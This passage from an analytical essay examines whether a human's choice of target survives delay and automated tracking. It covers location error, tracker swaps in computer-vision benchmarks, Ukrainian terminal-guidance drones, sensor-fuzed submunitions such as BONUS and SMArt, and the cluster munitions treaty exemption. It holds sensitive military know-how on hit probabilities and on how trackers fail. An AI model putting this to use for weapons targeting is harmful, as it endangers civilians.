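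For roughly the first 40 seconds, though, the road lowers the chance. After five seconds it is about 71%, compared with about 96% when the same vehicles are scattered over open country. The crew would have only a fifth of a second before it fell below 95%. The road limits where the truck can go but also puts the other vehicles there, and over a short delay the crowding has the larger effect.

An ammunition truck is also quite likely to be travelling in a convoy of vehicles that look just like it. The average vehicle density for the district is then almost useless to the crew for estimating the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle.

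Sensors can help by telling objects apart. If a seeker correctly rejects a fraction $q$ of the other vehicles, the effective density falls to $D(1-q)$. A seeker that rejects four out of five raises the truck's five seconds to about 13. To reach a minute, it would have to reject 99 out of 100. That might be feasible if the other vehicles are family cars, but is much less likely if they are lorries of the same make.

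### How old the information is in practice

Armed forces have tried for decades to shorten the delay between detecting a target and attacking it, which they call the sensor-to-shooter time. Published figures for this time are often goals or planning assumptions and don't always measure the same thing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* reports that around 2000 the American general John Jumper challenged the air force to destroy emerging targets in "single-digit minutes". A truck moving at 15 metres per second could travel 8.1 kilometres in nine minutes.

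Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* gives Jumper's definition of the "kill chain" as the time from when a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it. This excludes the weapon's flight time, so if the weapon is a bomb steering to coordinates, the position keeps ageing after the measured period ends. GAO's *Joint Warfighting* (2001), a review by the US government's audit office of attacks on targets such as mobile missile launchers, found that the services were improving the process.

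Cannon's figure of 280 seconds is more useful here because it runs from when the sensor detects the target to when the warhead functions. It assumes a nominal mission with 20 seconds for command decisions, 20 for the launcher and 240 for a flight of about 40 kilometres. Cannon considered time the biggest cause of error and the only one with much room for improvement.

Newer command systems mainly aim to speed up decisions. Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports that the US Army's new network, NGC2, is supposed to do this and improve communications under fire. In Cannon's example, instant decisions would reduce the error only from 336 to 312 metres, because most of the delay is flight time. They would help far more when approval takes half an hour.

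Deciding quickly can conflict with deciding carefully. Cannon expected that software could match weapons to targets, but that people would still have to consider civilian harm and the risk to friendly troops case by case. If this review added five minutes to the example, the location error would grow to about 696 metres. The crew could reasonably deliberate first and then look at the truck again just before launch. That keeps the location up to date, as long as a sensor can still see the truck and the crew can tell that it is the same one.

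### How updates reset the clock

A crew or a surveillance aircraft can also send the missile a new position in flight. In the velocity formula, $t$ is then the time since the latest update instead of the original sighting. If Cannon's missile receives its last update 30 seconds before impact, with the same errors in position and velocity, its total error falls from 336 to about 39 metres.

How often a missile needs updates depends on its own capabilities. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) calculated the update rate for a target moving at up to 40 knots (about 20 metres per second) and manoeuvring to avoid attack. The calculation assumed that objects a sensor could mistake for the target were about 900 metres apart on average. In the two cases where a sensor has to find the target again, it required the sensor to succeed 90% of the time.

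| Weapon | Report needed every | Accuracy of each report | Greatest delay in delivering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched from an aircraft whose sensor rejects 80% of false matches | 75 s | 150 m | 5 s |
| Carries a simple seeker that can't tell objects apart | 30 s | 150 m | 2.5 s |
| Has no seeker and destroys anything within 60 m | 5 s | 20 m | 1 s |

When a sensor can find the target again, the intervals are much longer than the five seconds for the truck, where the crew knows only its top speed. A steady stream of reports lets software estimate the target's speed and heading, and a target that keeps dodging makes less progress. The information can be slightly older than the interval, because a weapon may arrive just before the next report. The simple seeker may be using a position 32.5 seconds old.

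JSTARS, an American radar aircraft of the time, could report about every 30 seconds over thousands of square miles, so the committee thought that weapons with seekers could get the reports they needed fairly easily. The weapon without a seeker needed reports that were very hard to provide.

The results depended mostly on how many false matches were nearby. Vehicles in a military convoy may be only about 45 metres apart, and the committee concluded that an attack at that spacing would need far more accurate reports or a sensor that can recognise the target. The simple seeker had to reject about 60 or 70% of false matches before it could work with significantly less frequent or less accurate reports. National Academies' *Weapons*, another appendix to the same study, treats the acceptable delay and location error as depending on the type of target, so the engineers who design these weapons evidently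 don't expect one time limit to suit them all.

Automatic updates can keep a target's position current without any person looking at the target. Suppose a crew last saw a truck 40 minutes ago, but a radar aircraft tracks it automatically and sends its position to the missile every 30 seconds. The position is at most half a minute old, but the latency since a person last saw the truck is still 40 minutes. The missile may find the truck easily, but a bus that no person has seen may now be beside it. Updates also help only if they describe the same truck, which becomes doubtful when a sensor loses its lock or two vehicles pass close together.

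### Two missiles that hit another ship

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at British ships. According to the Royal Navy (2021), the attackers hoped to hit an aircraft carrier, but the missiles locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies. Twelve men died. Royal Museums Greenwich says two missiles hit the ship, but other accounts say one.

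The British had fired chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar and create false targets. A photo caption in *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, on a website about the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, says the frigate's chaff may have diverted a missile towards *Atlantic Conveyor*. A more detailed reconstruction, *Atlantic Conveyor*, suggests the missiles discarded a false target near *Ambuscade* and searched again. The carrier *Hermes* was pointing towards the missiles and *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning almost side-on, so the merchant ship would have looked larger on their radar. This is plausible, but nobody could directly observe why the missiles homed in on the merchant ship.

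An old position probably wasn't the main problem. The aircraft fired from about 30 miles away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly three minutes, during which even a ship doing 30 knots moves less than three kilometres. But the ships were sailing as a group, and the chaff added more false matches. The open-sea density in the truck-and-ship table would have greatly understated the risk to bystanders. A higher average density wouldn't have captured the effect of *Atlantic Conveyor*'s turn either.

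The other case happened in peacetime, in December 1988, when an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. According to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the Navy said the missile's guidance system locked on to the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* instead. The missile killed a crewman. Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) adds that the aircraft had launched it from beyond visual range of both ships.

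The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters. Its captain, P.M. Mirchandani, told the Associated Press that he had been following a course the Navy gave him, and that 40 minutes before the strike the Navy had told him he was clear of the danger area. A Navy spokesman said that crews normally survey the area thoroughly before firing and that an inquiry would establish whether they had done so.

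At the speed and range the Navy gave, the missile could have flown for at most about six minutes, and its intended target was a hulk that was probably hardly moving. The crew could therefore have known exactly where the target was and still have been wrong about what else was near it. The Navy had closed the area to shipping, so the expected density of other ships was zero. At that density, $e^{-DA}$ gives a 100% chance that the target is alone, however large the search area. If the captain's account is right, the Navy's information about his ship may have been 40 minutes old, and a freighter doing 15 knots covers about 18 kilometres in that time.

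## Whether a lock stays on the object the person chose

If a missile keeps the ammunition truck in view until impact, it hardly matters how long ago the crew last recorded the truck's position. The view that a designation lasts while the weapon follows the same object assumes that software can keep following that object. Computer-vision researchers have tested a civilian version of this task for years. Their results suggest that software can usually follow an object for short periods, but often fails when the object disappears for a while or has lookalikes nearby.

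### How a tracker follows an object

A person marks a truck in one camera image. Later images don't come with the truck labeled, so the tracker searches each one for the region that best matches its stored information about the truck. It usually searches near the truck's last position or where the truck's estimated speed should have taken it. It then updates the stored information, because the truck looks different as it turns or gets closer.

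Most leading trackers now build on Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), including 92% of the entries in this year's main tracking competition, according to *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026). One version, SAM 2, stores the image in which a person marked the object and the six most recent images, which have outlines that the tracker drew itself. In each new image, it draws three possible outlines and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. Because six of the seven stored outlines are the tracker's own, one mistake can lead to others.

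The link to the chosen truck can break in three ways:

- **Drift.** The outline takes in a strip of hedge, the tracker stores the hedge as part of the truck, and after enough of these errors it is following the hedge.
- **Loss.** The truck goes behind an obstacle. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, point out that SAM 2's memory then quickly fills with images that don't show the target, which makes it harder to find again.
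- **Swap.** A similar lorry passes close by, and the tracker follows that instead.

Swaps are probably the most dangerous for bystanders, because they direct the weapon at another vehicle. They can also go unnoticed. Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, warn that trackers of every kind sometimes report a false match with high confidence. (Several of them work at a Franco-German defence research institute.)

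There may still be a warning before a tracker switches to the wrong object. Videnović and colleagues found that just before SAM 2 jumps to a lookalike, one of the two outlines it rejected often already covers that lookalike. When they used this signal to choose which images the tracker keeps in memory, the share of images in which it was on target rose from 88.7% to 94.4%.

### How researchers score trackers

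The basic measure is overlap, which is the area shared by the tracker's outline and the object's true outline, divided by the total area the two outlines cover. The success rate is the share of images in which the overlap meets a set threshold.

When a tracker follows many objects at once, researchers also count identity switches, the times when it gives an object a different label from before. The count doesn't show how long each mistake lasted, so they add a score called IDF1:

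$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of detections with the right identity, $FP$ the number with a wrong one or with no real object, and $FN$ the number of times the tracker missed an object or mislabelled it. If a tracker follows the truck for 60 images and then a lorry for 40, while the truck stays in view, its score for the truck is 60%.

Tests of re-detection use videos in which the target disappears and returns. They measure how often the tracker finds the target when it is visible and how often its reported positions are right.

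A missile crew would care most about the last image before impact, and none of these scores measures that image separately. Borne and colleagues come closer by measuring how much of a video passes before the overlap first falls to zero.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Čížek and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that decides which images the newer SAM 3 keeps in memory. It achieved the best results on 10 of their 12 benchmarks. Four of these are especially relevant here (all scores are out of 100):

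| Benchmark | Main difficulty | SAM 3 | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOTS2026 | Mixed, including lookalikes and absences | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| VOT-LT2022 | Finding the target again after long absences | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| DiDi | Lookalikes | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| MOSEv2 | Crowding and disappearances | 59.8 | 60.9 |

These scores also penalise imprecise outlines, so a score of 70 doesn't mean the tracker was on the wrong object 30% of the time. The tracker that was on target in 94.4% of DiDi's images had a quality score of 69.4.

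DiDi is a hard test because in each of its 180 videos, at least a third of the images contain a sizeable region that resembles the target. Videnović and colleagues chose the videos from a pool of 808. They average 1,500 images, or about 50 seconds at the usual rate of 30 per second. MOSEv2 is more crowded, averaging 13.6 lookalikes per target according to *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025).

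In *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 trackers on video from a small drone that made deliberately abrupt manoeuvres 80 to 120 metres above roads, campuses and industrial sites. The best tracker had an IDF1 score of 74.8% and made 256 identity switches, while ByteTrack, a well-known older one, scored 60.8% and made 3,136. The two were almost equally good at detecting objects, so a tracker that detects objects well can still confuse them with one another.

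Tracking gets worse in longer videos and more crowded scenes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how much tracking errors, as opposed to other mistakes, lowered trackers' scores. For one method the loss grew from 11 points in sparse scenes to 31 in dense ones, and for another from 17 to 29. Losses also rose sharply with video length, though the group of longest videos contained only seven videos.

Borne and colleagues added artificial obstacles to drone videos and simulated a tracker that handles ten images a second, about what a small onboard computer can manage. One standard tracker, MixFormerV2, had these results:

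| Videos with | Images on target | Share of video before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 52.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookalikes | 70.3% | 50.6% |
| Fast motion | 36.2% | 14.9% |

In simulation, adding a filter that predicts the target's movement raised the share of video before the first failure from 44.5% to 60.3% across all the videos. On a real onboard computer, the benefit disappeared (51.0% without the filter and 49.8% with it). The researchers attribute this mostly to communication delays between parts of the system.

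### What civilian video leaves out

These results are better evidence about what makes tracking hard than about how often a weapon will hit the wrong object. Researchers choose difficult videos, so the failure rates are probably too high for a lone truck on an open road. The truck also fills more of each image as the weapon approaches it.

Tests on recorded video also make trackers look better than they would be in a weapon. The camera keeps pointing at the target after the tracker has lost it. Borne and colleagues note that the tracker may then return to the target by chance, which inflates its success rate. In a missile, the tracker also steers, so if it switches to the wrong vehicle, the missile turns towards that vehicle and the chosen target may leave the picture for good. Drivers in civilian videos also usually aren't trying to escape.

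Some researchers let the tracker steer the drone. In *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026), a small drone kept following a person in black and ignored a person in red, but a powerful computer on the ground did the processing. Telling black clothes from red is also much easier than telling apart two lorries of the same make.

### What a constant swap rate would imply

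Suppose a tracker has a chance $\lambda$ per second of swapping to another object, and never swaps back. The chance of flying for $t$ seconds without a swap then has the same form as the chance that the truck is alone in an area:

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a missile loses the chosen truck at a rate of 0.005 per second, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that it is still following that truck is 95% after 10 seconds, 74% after 60 seconds and 22% after five minutes. On these numbers, a lock that is adequate for a short final approach would be too unreliable for a long pursuit.

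The swap rate isn't constant in practice, because a lock can swap only when a similar vehicle is close by. It may be more realistic to assume that each close pass by a similar lorry has a 5% chance of causing a swap. One pass every ten seconds then gives nearly the same results as before. On an empty road, the lock might last for the whole five minutes. In a village with a pass every two seconds, the chance that the lock is still on the chosen lorry falls to about 21% within one minute.

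An average swap rate can also mislead. If half of all flights have no swap risk and the other half have a rate of 0.01 per second, the average at launch is still 0.005. But after five minutes, 52% of the missiles would still be following the right truck, instead of the 22% expected if every flight had the average rate. Nearly all the remaining risk would fall on the flights through traffic, so a commander needs to know the rate for the road in question.

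### Ukrainian drones in the last stretch

Ukraine has used this kind of lock on a large scale because jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks on, and software flies the drone the last stretch to the target. Janes (2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance.

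Manufacturers supply many of the published lock distances. TAF Drones gives 500 metres for its module, but only 150 metres for moving targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Mass Produce Last Mile Smart Drone System*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that ZIR System claims 1 kilometre. CSIS's own figures are an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 in ideal conditions. These sources don't give flight times, so the table assumes a speed of 90 kilometres an hour and a stationary target, and applies the invented swap rate of 0.005 per second.

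| Lock distance | Time to impact | Chance of still following the chosen object |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 6 s | 97% |
| 500 m | 20 s | 90% |
| 1 km | 40 s | 82% |
| 2 km | 80 s | 67% |

The longer distances may be optimistic. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said small drones' cameras can't recognise targets at 500 metres and the drones have trouble following moving targets.

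The hit rates vary even more. CSIS reports from its interviews that guidance over the last stretch raises success from 10–20% to 70–80%. Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* quotes an unnamed Ukrainian official who put the rate for manual drones at 30–50% and predicted 80% with the new software. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel's figure of over 80% for the Hornet. Guidance seems to help a lot, but it multiplies success by about five or by less than two, depending on which baseline is right.

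These figures are also weak evidence about swaps. Much of the improvement comes from drones that keep flying when jamming cuts the link, and nobody seems to have published how often a drone hits a different object from the one its pilot marked. As a rough upper limit, if 20–30% of guided drones fail during a 40-second approach and every failure is a swap, swaps occur at about 0.006 to 0.009 per second. The true rate is probably lower because many failures must have other causes, but it could be higher if crews count hits on the wrong vehicle as successes.

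Locks have failed in individual cases. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a Ukrainian commander says that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its locks.

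It is also not always clear that the pilot chose a particular object. In a November 2025 Reuters report, Pavlov and Hunder quote a Ukrainian pilot whose guidance system is trained to recognise cars, motorcycles and other classes of object. If he places a marker while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the system "will already adjust to it". If two cars are near the marker, the software may be choosing between them before the lock begins.

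### Whether regaining the truck is a new selection

Suppose the missile loses the truck under trees and then locks on to a vehicle that comes out. Whether the crew's designation still applies seems to depend on what the missile used to match that vehicle to the truck.

After a short gap in observation, a tracker can recognise the truck mainly by its position. If it knows the truck's velocity to within 1.2 metres per second, the figure in Cannon's missile example, its predicted position is off by about 4 metres after three seconds. That is less than the length of the truck, so there is hardly room for another vehicle to take its place. After a minute the error is about 72 metres, which leaves room for several trucks, and it is far larger if the driver stopped during the gap.

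The tracker then has to rely on appearance. A torn tarpaulin or an unusual load might identify this particular truck, and a tracker that matched such a feature would fairly be continuing the crew's choice. But a cheap camera several hundred metres away may show only a lorry of about the right size and colour. If the missile accepts the first vehicle that fits this description, it is making a new selection, much as if it were searching an area with a target profile, even though the profile came from a truck that someone had marked.

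### What an abort rule would cost

A rule could require the missile to break off if it loses the truck for longer than a set time. The cost depends on how often losses happen and how long they last. Suppose losses occur once every 100 seconds on average, last three seconds on average with exponentially distributed lengths, and the flight takes 40 seconds. If the rule allows a loss of $\tau$ seconds, the share of flights aborted is about

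$$1-e^{-0.4e^{-\tau/3}}.$$

| Loss allowed | Flights aborted |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 1 s | 25% |
| 3 s | 14% |
| 10 s | 1% |

With these invented numbers, allowing three seconds avoids more than half the aborts that the strictest rule would cause, and an object's position is still a good guide to its identity after that time. Even the strictest rule might be acceptable. If the aborted flights would have succeeded as often as the rest, the rule would lower CSIS's success rate of 70–80% to about 47–54%, still well above CSIS's figure for manual drones.

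The results from Borne and colleagues come closest to real evidence. In the videos with lookalikes, the tracker MixFormerV2 was on target in 70.3% of images, but its first failure came, on average, 50.6% of the way through. It was therefore back on target after a failure in at least 19.7% of images, which a rule that ended tracking at the first failure would have lost. Some of the recoveries were probably luck, so losing them would matter less than it appears.

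In war, the rule would probably abort more attacks than either calculation suggests, because drivers who knew about it could trigger it on purpose by parking under trees or releasing smoke.

A more basic weakness is that the rule works only when the tracker detects a loss. If the tracker switches to another object while still reporting a good match, the timer never starts. Designers could also make the missile break off when one of the tracker's rejected outlines falls on a different vehicle, the warning sign that Videnović and colleagues found in SAM 2. This would catch some swaps before they happened, but it would also abort many attacks on convoys, including military convoys in which the crew would have accepted hitting any of the trucks.

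## Whether choosing an area counts as choosing a target

To lock a weapon onto a target, someone has to mark a particular object. An artillery crew often has no object in view, because it fires at map coordinates many kilometres away. With sensor-fuzed submunitions, the crew chooses only an area of ground, and the submunitions find a vehicle within it. If the submunitions destroy a tank that an observer reported there, most people would say the crew chose the tank. It is harder to say the crew chose the target if the submunitions destroy a different vehicle, or if the crew was only guessing that the area contained vehicles.

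Scharre and Horowitz count these weapons as guided munitions, while the ICRC counts them as autonomous. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter submunitions, but it exempts some whose submunitions each look for "a single target object". One could read this exemption as a precedent in which states accepted a brief search of a small area as a form of human targeting.

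### From the shell to the vehicle

BONUS is a Swedish-French shell that fits ordinary 155 mm guns. KNDS, one of its manufacturers, says it reaches targets up to 35 kilometres away. According to Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, the shell ejects two cylinders between 800 and 2,200 metres above the target area. Each cylinder slows down and then releases a submunition, which unfolds small wings and falls at 45 metres per second, spinning 15 times a second. Its sensor points down at an angle, so its line of sight traces a spiral on the ground that tightens as the submunition falls.

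NDIA's *155 BONUS* (2002), a set of manufacturer's slides, gives 175 metres as the height at which the scan starts. Each submunition searches a circle 200 metres across, or about 32,000 square metres. At the stated speed the fall takes 3.9 seconds, enough for 58 turns, so the rings of the spiral are about 1.7 metres apart, too close for a tank to fit between them. BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition* could be read as giving 32,000 square metres for both submunitions together, but the slides clearly give it for each one.

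The newer version of BONUS compares an object's heat with a stored profile and measures its shape with a laser. It ignores anything too tall, too low or too wide. If heat and shape both match, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it at the vehicle's roof at more than two kilometres per second. The slug covers 200 metres in a tenth of a second, so nobody can intervene between the match and the impact. If the submunition finds no match, it destroys itself after a set time or when it hits the ground.

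SMArt 155, a German shell, also carries two submunitions, but they descend by parachute and use radar as well as infrared. Diehl BGT Defence (2008), one of its makers, gives a starting height of 150 metres and a search area of about 35,000 square metres. At an assumed descent speed of 15 metres per second, the search lasts at most ten seconds. Diehl (2007) adds that the submunition fires on the first pass that detects a match, without looking for a better one. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself at a set height, and if that fails, the dying battery triggers the charge.

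The American CBU-97 bomb and its guided version, the CBU-105, each release ten canisters called BLU-108s, which hang upright from parachutes. Near the ground, each canister drops its parachute and fires a small rocket that makes it spin and climb. It then throws off four disc-shaped submunitions called Skeets, which search separate patches of ground with infrared and laser sensors. A Skeet that finds no target destroys itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground. If it lands intact, its battery should run out within minutes.

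| | BONUS | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submunitions that search | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Search area of each | 32,000 m² | about 35,000 m² | no figure |
| Search time | under 4 s | up to 10 s (assumed speed) | up to 8 s |
| Weight of each | 6.5 kg | 6–7 kg | 3.4 kg |

### What else is in the search area

The earlier formula for the chance that a truck is alone, $e^{-DA}$, applies here with an area of 0.032 square kilometres. The last column assumes a sensor that correctly rejects nine out of ten other vehicles.

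| Other vehicles per km² | No other vehicle in the area | No other vehicle that the sensor would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 73% | 97% |
| 100 | 4% | 73% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 20% |

In quiet countryside, a crew that knows of one tank in the area can be fairly sure that the submunition will either find that tank or find nothing. In a town, the result depends almost entirely on how well the sensor tells vehicles apart. Jenzen-Jones reports that recent models do this better, but that older ones still in service have a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles.

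A seeker that searches outwards usually reaches the intended target first, but a tightening spiral works the other way round. If the tank is in the middle of the circle, the sensor sweeps over everything near the edge before it gets to the tank, and a submunition that fires at its first match will hit the outermost vehicle that it accepts. The crew's best guess about the tank's position therefore gets the lowest priority. (The submunition may drift or miss a vehicle on one pass, so this is a tendency and not a rule.)

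The search area may also be in the wrong place, since BONUS and SMArt are unguided. If it is centred 100 metres from where the crew intended, only 39% of it lies inside the intended area. To allow for an error of that size in any direction, the crew would have to know what is in a circle 400 metres across. With two other vehicles per square kilometre, there is a 78% chance that this larger circle contains none of them.

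Manufacturers present the search as a way to compensate for not knowing exactly where the target is. General Dynamics' *SMArt 155* (2017) calls the shell very effective "against targets with large target location errors". This fits the idea that a person chooses the vehicle and the sensor only corrects the aim, as with Second World War homing torpedoes. But a crew can also rely on the search to fire when it has no particular vehicle in mind.

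### Iraq, Yemen and Ukraine

American forces used sensor-fuzed weapons in both ways in Iraq in 2003. In April, near Kirkuk, an air controller named John Knight asked for 16 CBU-105s, carrying 640 Skeets in total, against a force spread along a four-kilometre ridge. The force included armoured vehicles, guns, unarmoured support vehicles and soldiers. Knight later said that the bombs had destroyed more "in a matter of five minutes" than the same number of ordinary or satellite-guided bombs could have. Textron, which made the bomb, published this account, so it is not independent. Knight chose the ridge and the force holding it, and the Skeets selected which vehicles to hit.

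The US Army also fired 108 rounds of SADARM, an American shell much like SMArt, and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. Each round holds two submunitions, so that is one vehicle for every 4.5 submunitions. The rest may have missed, found nothing or hit vehicles that were already wrecked. Two artillery officers from the division reported that commanders asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire to destroy stationary vehicles. In those attacks, somebody had presumably seen a particular vehicle first.

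Jenzen-Jones draws on this experience to argue that sensor-fuzed weapons can spare civilians, because an army that lacks them may fire many more ordinary shells at the same area. That is a good argument about harm, but it doesn't show who chose the target. A gunner who shells a field with ordinary explosive has to treat everything in it as liable to be hit, while one who fires BONUS can think only about the tanks and may pay less attention to a tractor that the sensor could mistake for a tank.

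Evidence from later wars is mostly about submunitions that failed to explode. Knight credited the CBU-105 with a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones says real-world evidence clearly contradicts this. In 2015 Human Rights Watch documented a failed Skeet near al-Amar in Yemen. Failed submunitions were also found in Iraq, from SADARM, and in Syria, from a Russian bomb. Bomb-disposal experts still consider the Skeets far safer than older types.

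According to Jenzen-Jones, neither BONUS nor SMArt had seen combat by 2021. *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, from The Armourer's Bench, describes SMArt's later appearance in Ukraine's war with Russia. Nobody seems to have published how often a submunition hits a vehicle other than the one the crew or its observer intended, which is the information that would matter most here.

### Why states wrote the exemption

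The convention defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any munition that has all five of these characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each of them weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
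5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out for good.

Jenzen-Jones judges that BONUS, SMArt and SADARM meet all five conditions. The CBU-105 fails the conditions on number and weight, although it is the most accurately delivered of the weapons in the comparison.

The exemption came out of a campaign against the harm done by cluster bombs, which scatter explosives over wide areas during an attack and leave unexploded ones behind for years. The governments that started the negotiations had promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", as the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) records. That wording left room to argue that some weapons with submunitions don't cause such harm.

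UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty, describes how several governments tried to keep SMArt and BONUS out of the ban at a meeting in Wellington in February 2008. Many armed forces saw these weapons as a better way to attack scattered, moving armour than saturating the ground with bomblets. Norway, a leading supporter of the treaty, agreed that some sensor-fuzed weapons should stay legal because of their effects. Austria was moving towards a ban with almost no exemptions. Campaigners, including Richard Moyes, who later wrote about meaningful human control, questioned the governments closely. Their side distinguished an *exclusion*, for a weapon that does not have the effects of a cluster munition, from an *exception*, for one that does but somebody wants to keep.

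The final negotiations took place in Dublin that May. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on the definition, said delegates had tested each proposed condition against the need for accuracy and reliability, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Ninth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). Several delegations preferred a cumulative list, which would exempt a weapon from the ban only if it met every condition.

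The longest argument is in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (26 May 2008). Costa Rica, Mexico, Honduras, Uruguay and others wanted to delete the exemption, as did the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group. Venezuela saw no evidence that meeting every condition would prevent a weapon from being indiscriminate. Denmark and Finland considered an exemption necessary, though Finland doubted the limits on number and weight. Spain called the number arbitrary. The ICRC backed the weight condition, which Norway had proposed, because it would stop states from getting round a limit on numbers by other means.

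Germany gave the plainest explanation of the exemption, which was meant to ban munitions for area targets and allow munitions for point targets. A draft condition used the phrase "point target", but Morocco found this too vague. In the informal talks, delegates agreed to build on a NATO definition by adding the words "on a single object". The word "single" therefore seems to contrast one vehicle with a whole area. It does not specify who picks the vehicle. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) puts the same condition slightly more clearly, requiring the submunition to engage "a target that is a single object".

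Dozens of delegations spoke that afternoon, and the summary record doesn't show any of them asking whether a person or a sensor would choose the vehicle. Spain came closest, asking for a definition of "pre-defined area" to prevent indiscriminate use against non-military targets. The term evidently appeared in the draft condition. A defined search area might have made the exemption depend on what the gunner knew about the ground, but the final text does not mention a search area.

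Delegates accepted the treaty as a package on 28 May, though Jamaica still thought the exemption should have been left out and Honduras also had difficulty with it. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records the conference president telling delegates that the definition banned every cluster munition ever used in war. This was true only because the new definition didn't count SADARM as a cluster munition; American gunners had fired it in Iraq five years earlier.

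Austria suggested that review conferences could look at the definition again. The third one met in Vientiane in September 2026, but states don't seem to have reopened the exemption. Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) describes an opening devoted to clearing land and helping victims. Some 80 million submunitions failed to explode in Laos. The conference's five-year action plan goes further than before on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

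### Whether a few seconds of search keep the choice human

The treaty is weak evidence that choosing a small area amounts to choosing a target. It bans a bomb that carries 15 Russian SPBE-D submunitions, but Jenzen-Jones concludes that a rocket carrying five would be legal, even though the sensor finds vehicles in the same way in both cases. If the exemption were based on human choice, the size of the search area would matter much more than the number of submunitions. But the treaty's five conditions would allow nine heavy submunitions to search over a city for an hour, provided that each attacked only one object and could destroy and deactivate itself.

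People who think that the gunner chooses the target do not need the treaty to support their view. Their best evidence is that the search leaves very little time for the area to change. At the rate assumed earlier for a market town, the chance that an unforeseen object appears in a BONUS search area during the four seconds of scanning is about 0.07%.

However, a short search doesn't help with vehicles already in the area, so the table's 4% for a crowded area would not improve even if the scan took a millisecond. The crew's information also predates the scan. If the shell takes 90 seconds to arrive and an observer last looked at the moment of firing, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could have entered the area from 1.25 kilometres away.

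The crew's knowledge of the patch matters more. Choosing the area seems to amount to choosing the target if, when the crew fires, it has good reason to think it knows every object there that the sensor would accept, and it means to attack any of them. One tank in an otherwise empty field meets this test. So do six tanks in the same field, even though the submunitions determine which two get hit, because the crew has chosen the group and doesn't mind which two those are. A tank beside two tractors fails if the sensor might accept a tractor, even if the crew knows the tractors are there, because the crew doesn't mean to attack them.

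Firing at a wood where the crew only suspects that tanks are hiding also doesn't count as choosing a target. The submunition may well find a tank, and the attack may succeed, but the crew has chosen only a place and a type of vehicle. The operator of a Harpy makes the same kind of choice about radars, at a much larger scale. The smaller scale makes mistakes less likely, which is a good reason to regulate the two weapons differently, but it doesn't mean the crew has chosen a particular tank.

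Scharre and Horowitz could reply that no army wastes such expensive shells on guesses. American officials estimated in 2002 that a BONUS round would cost $25,000–35,000 and a SMArt round $50,000–60,000, which gives this reply some support. But the argument depends on price, so a cheaper submunition would weaken it.

### A box around a convoy or a city block

The same test gives different results for two boxes that look alike on a map. In the first, an observer has watched ten military trucks drive along a road 50 metres apart, and draws a box around the whole column, which is 450 metres long. A submunition with trucks in its target profile and a search area the size of BONUS's would find four or five of them. The observer has identified each truck as part of the convoy, although nobody has decided which one to destroy.

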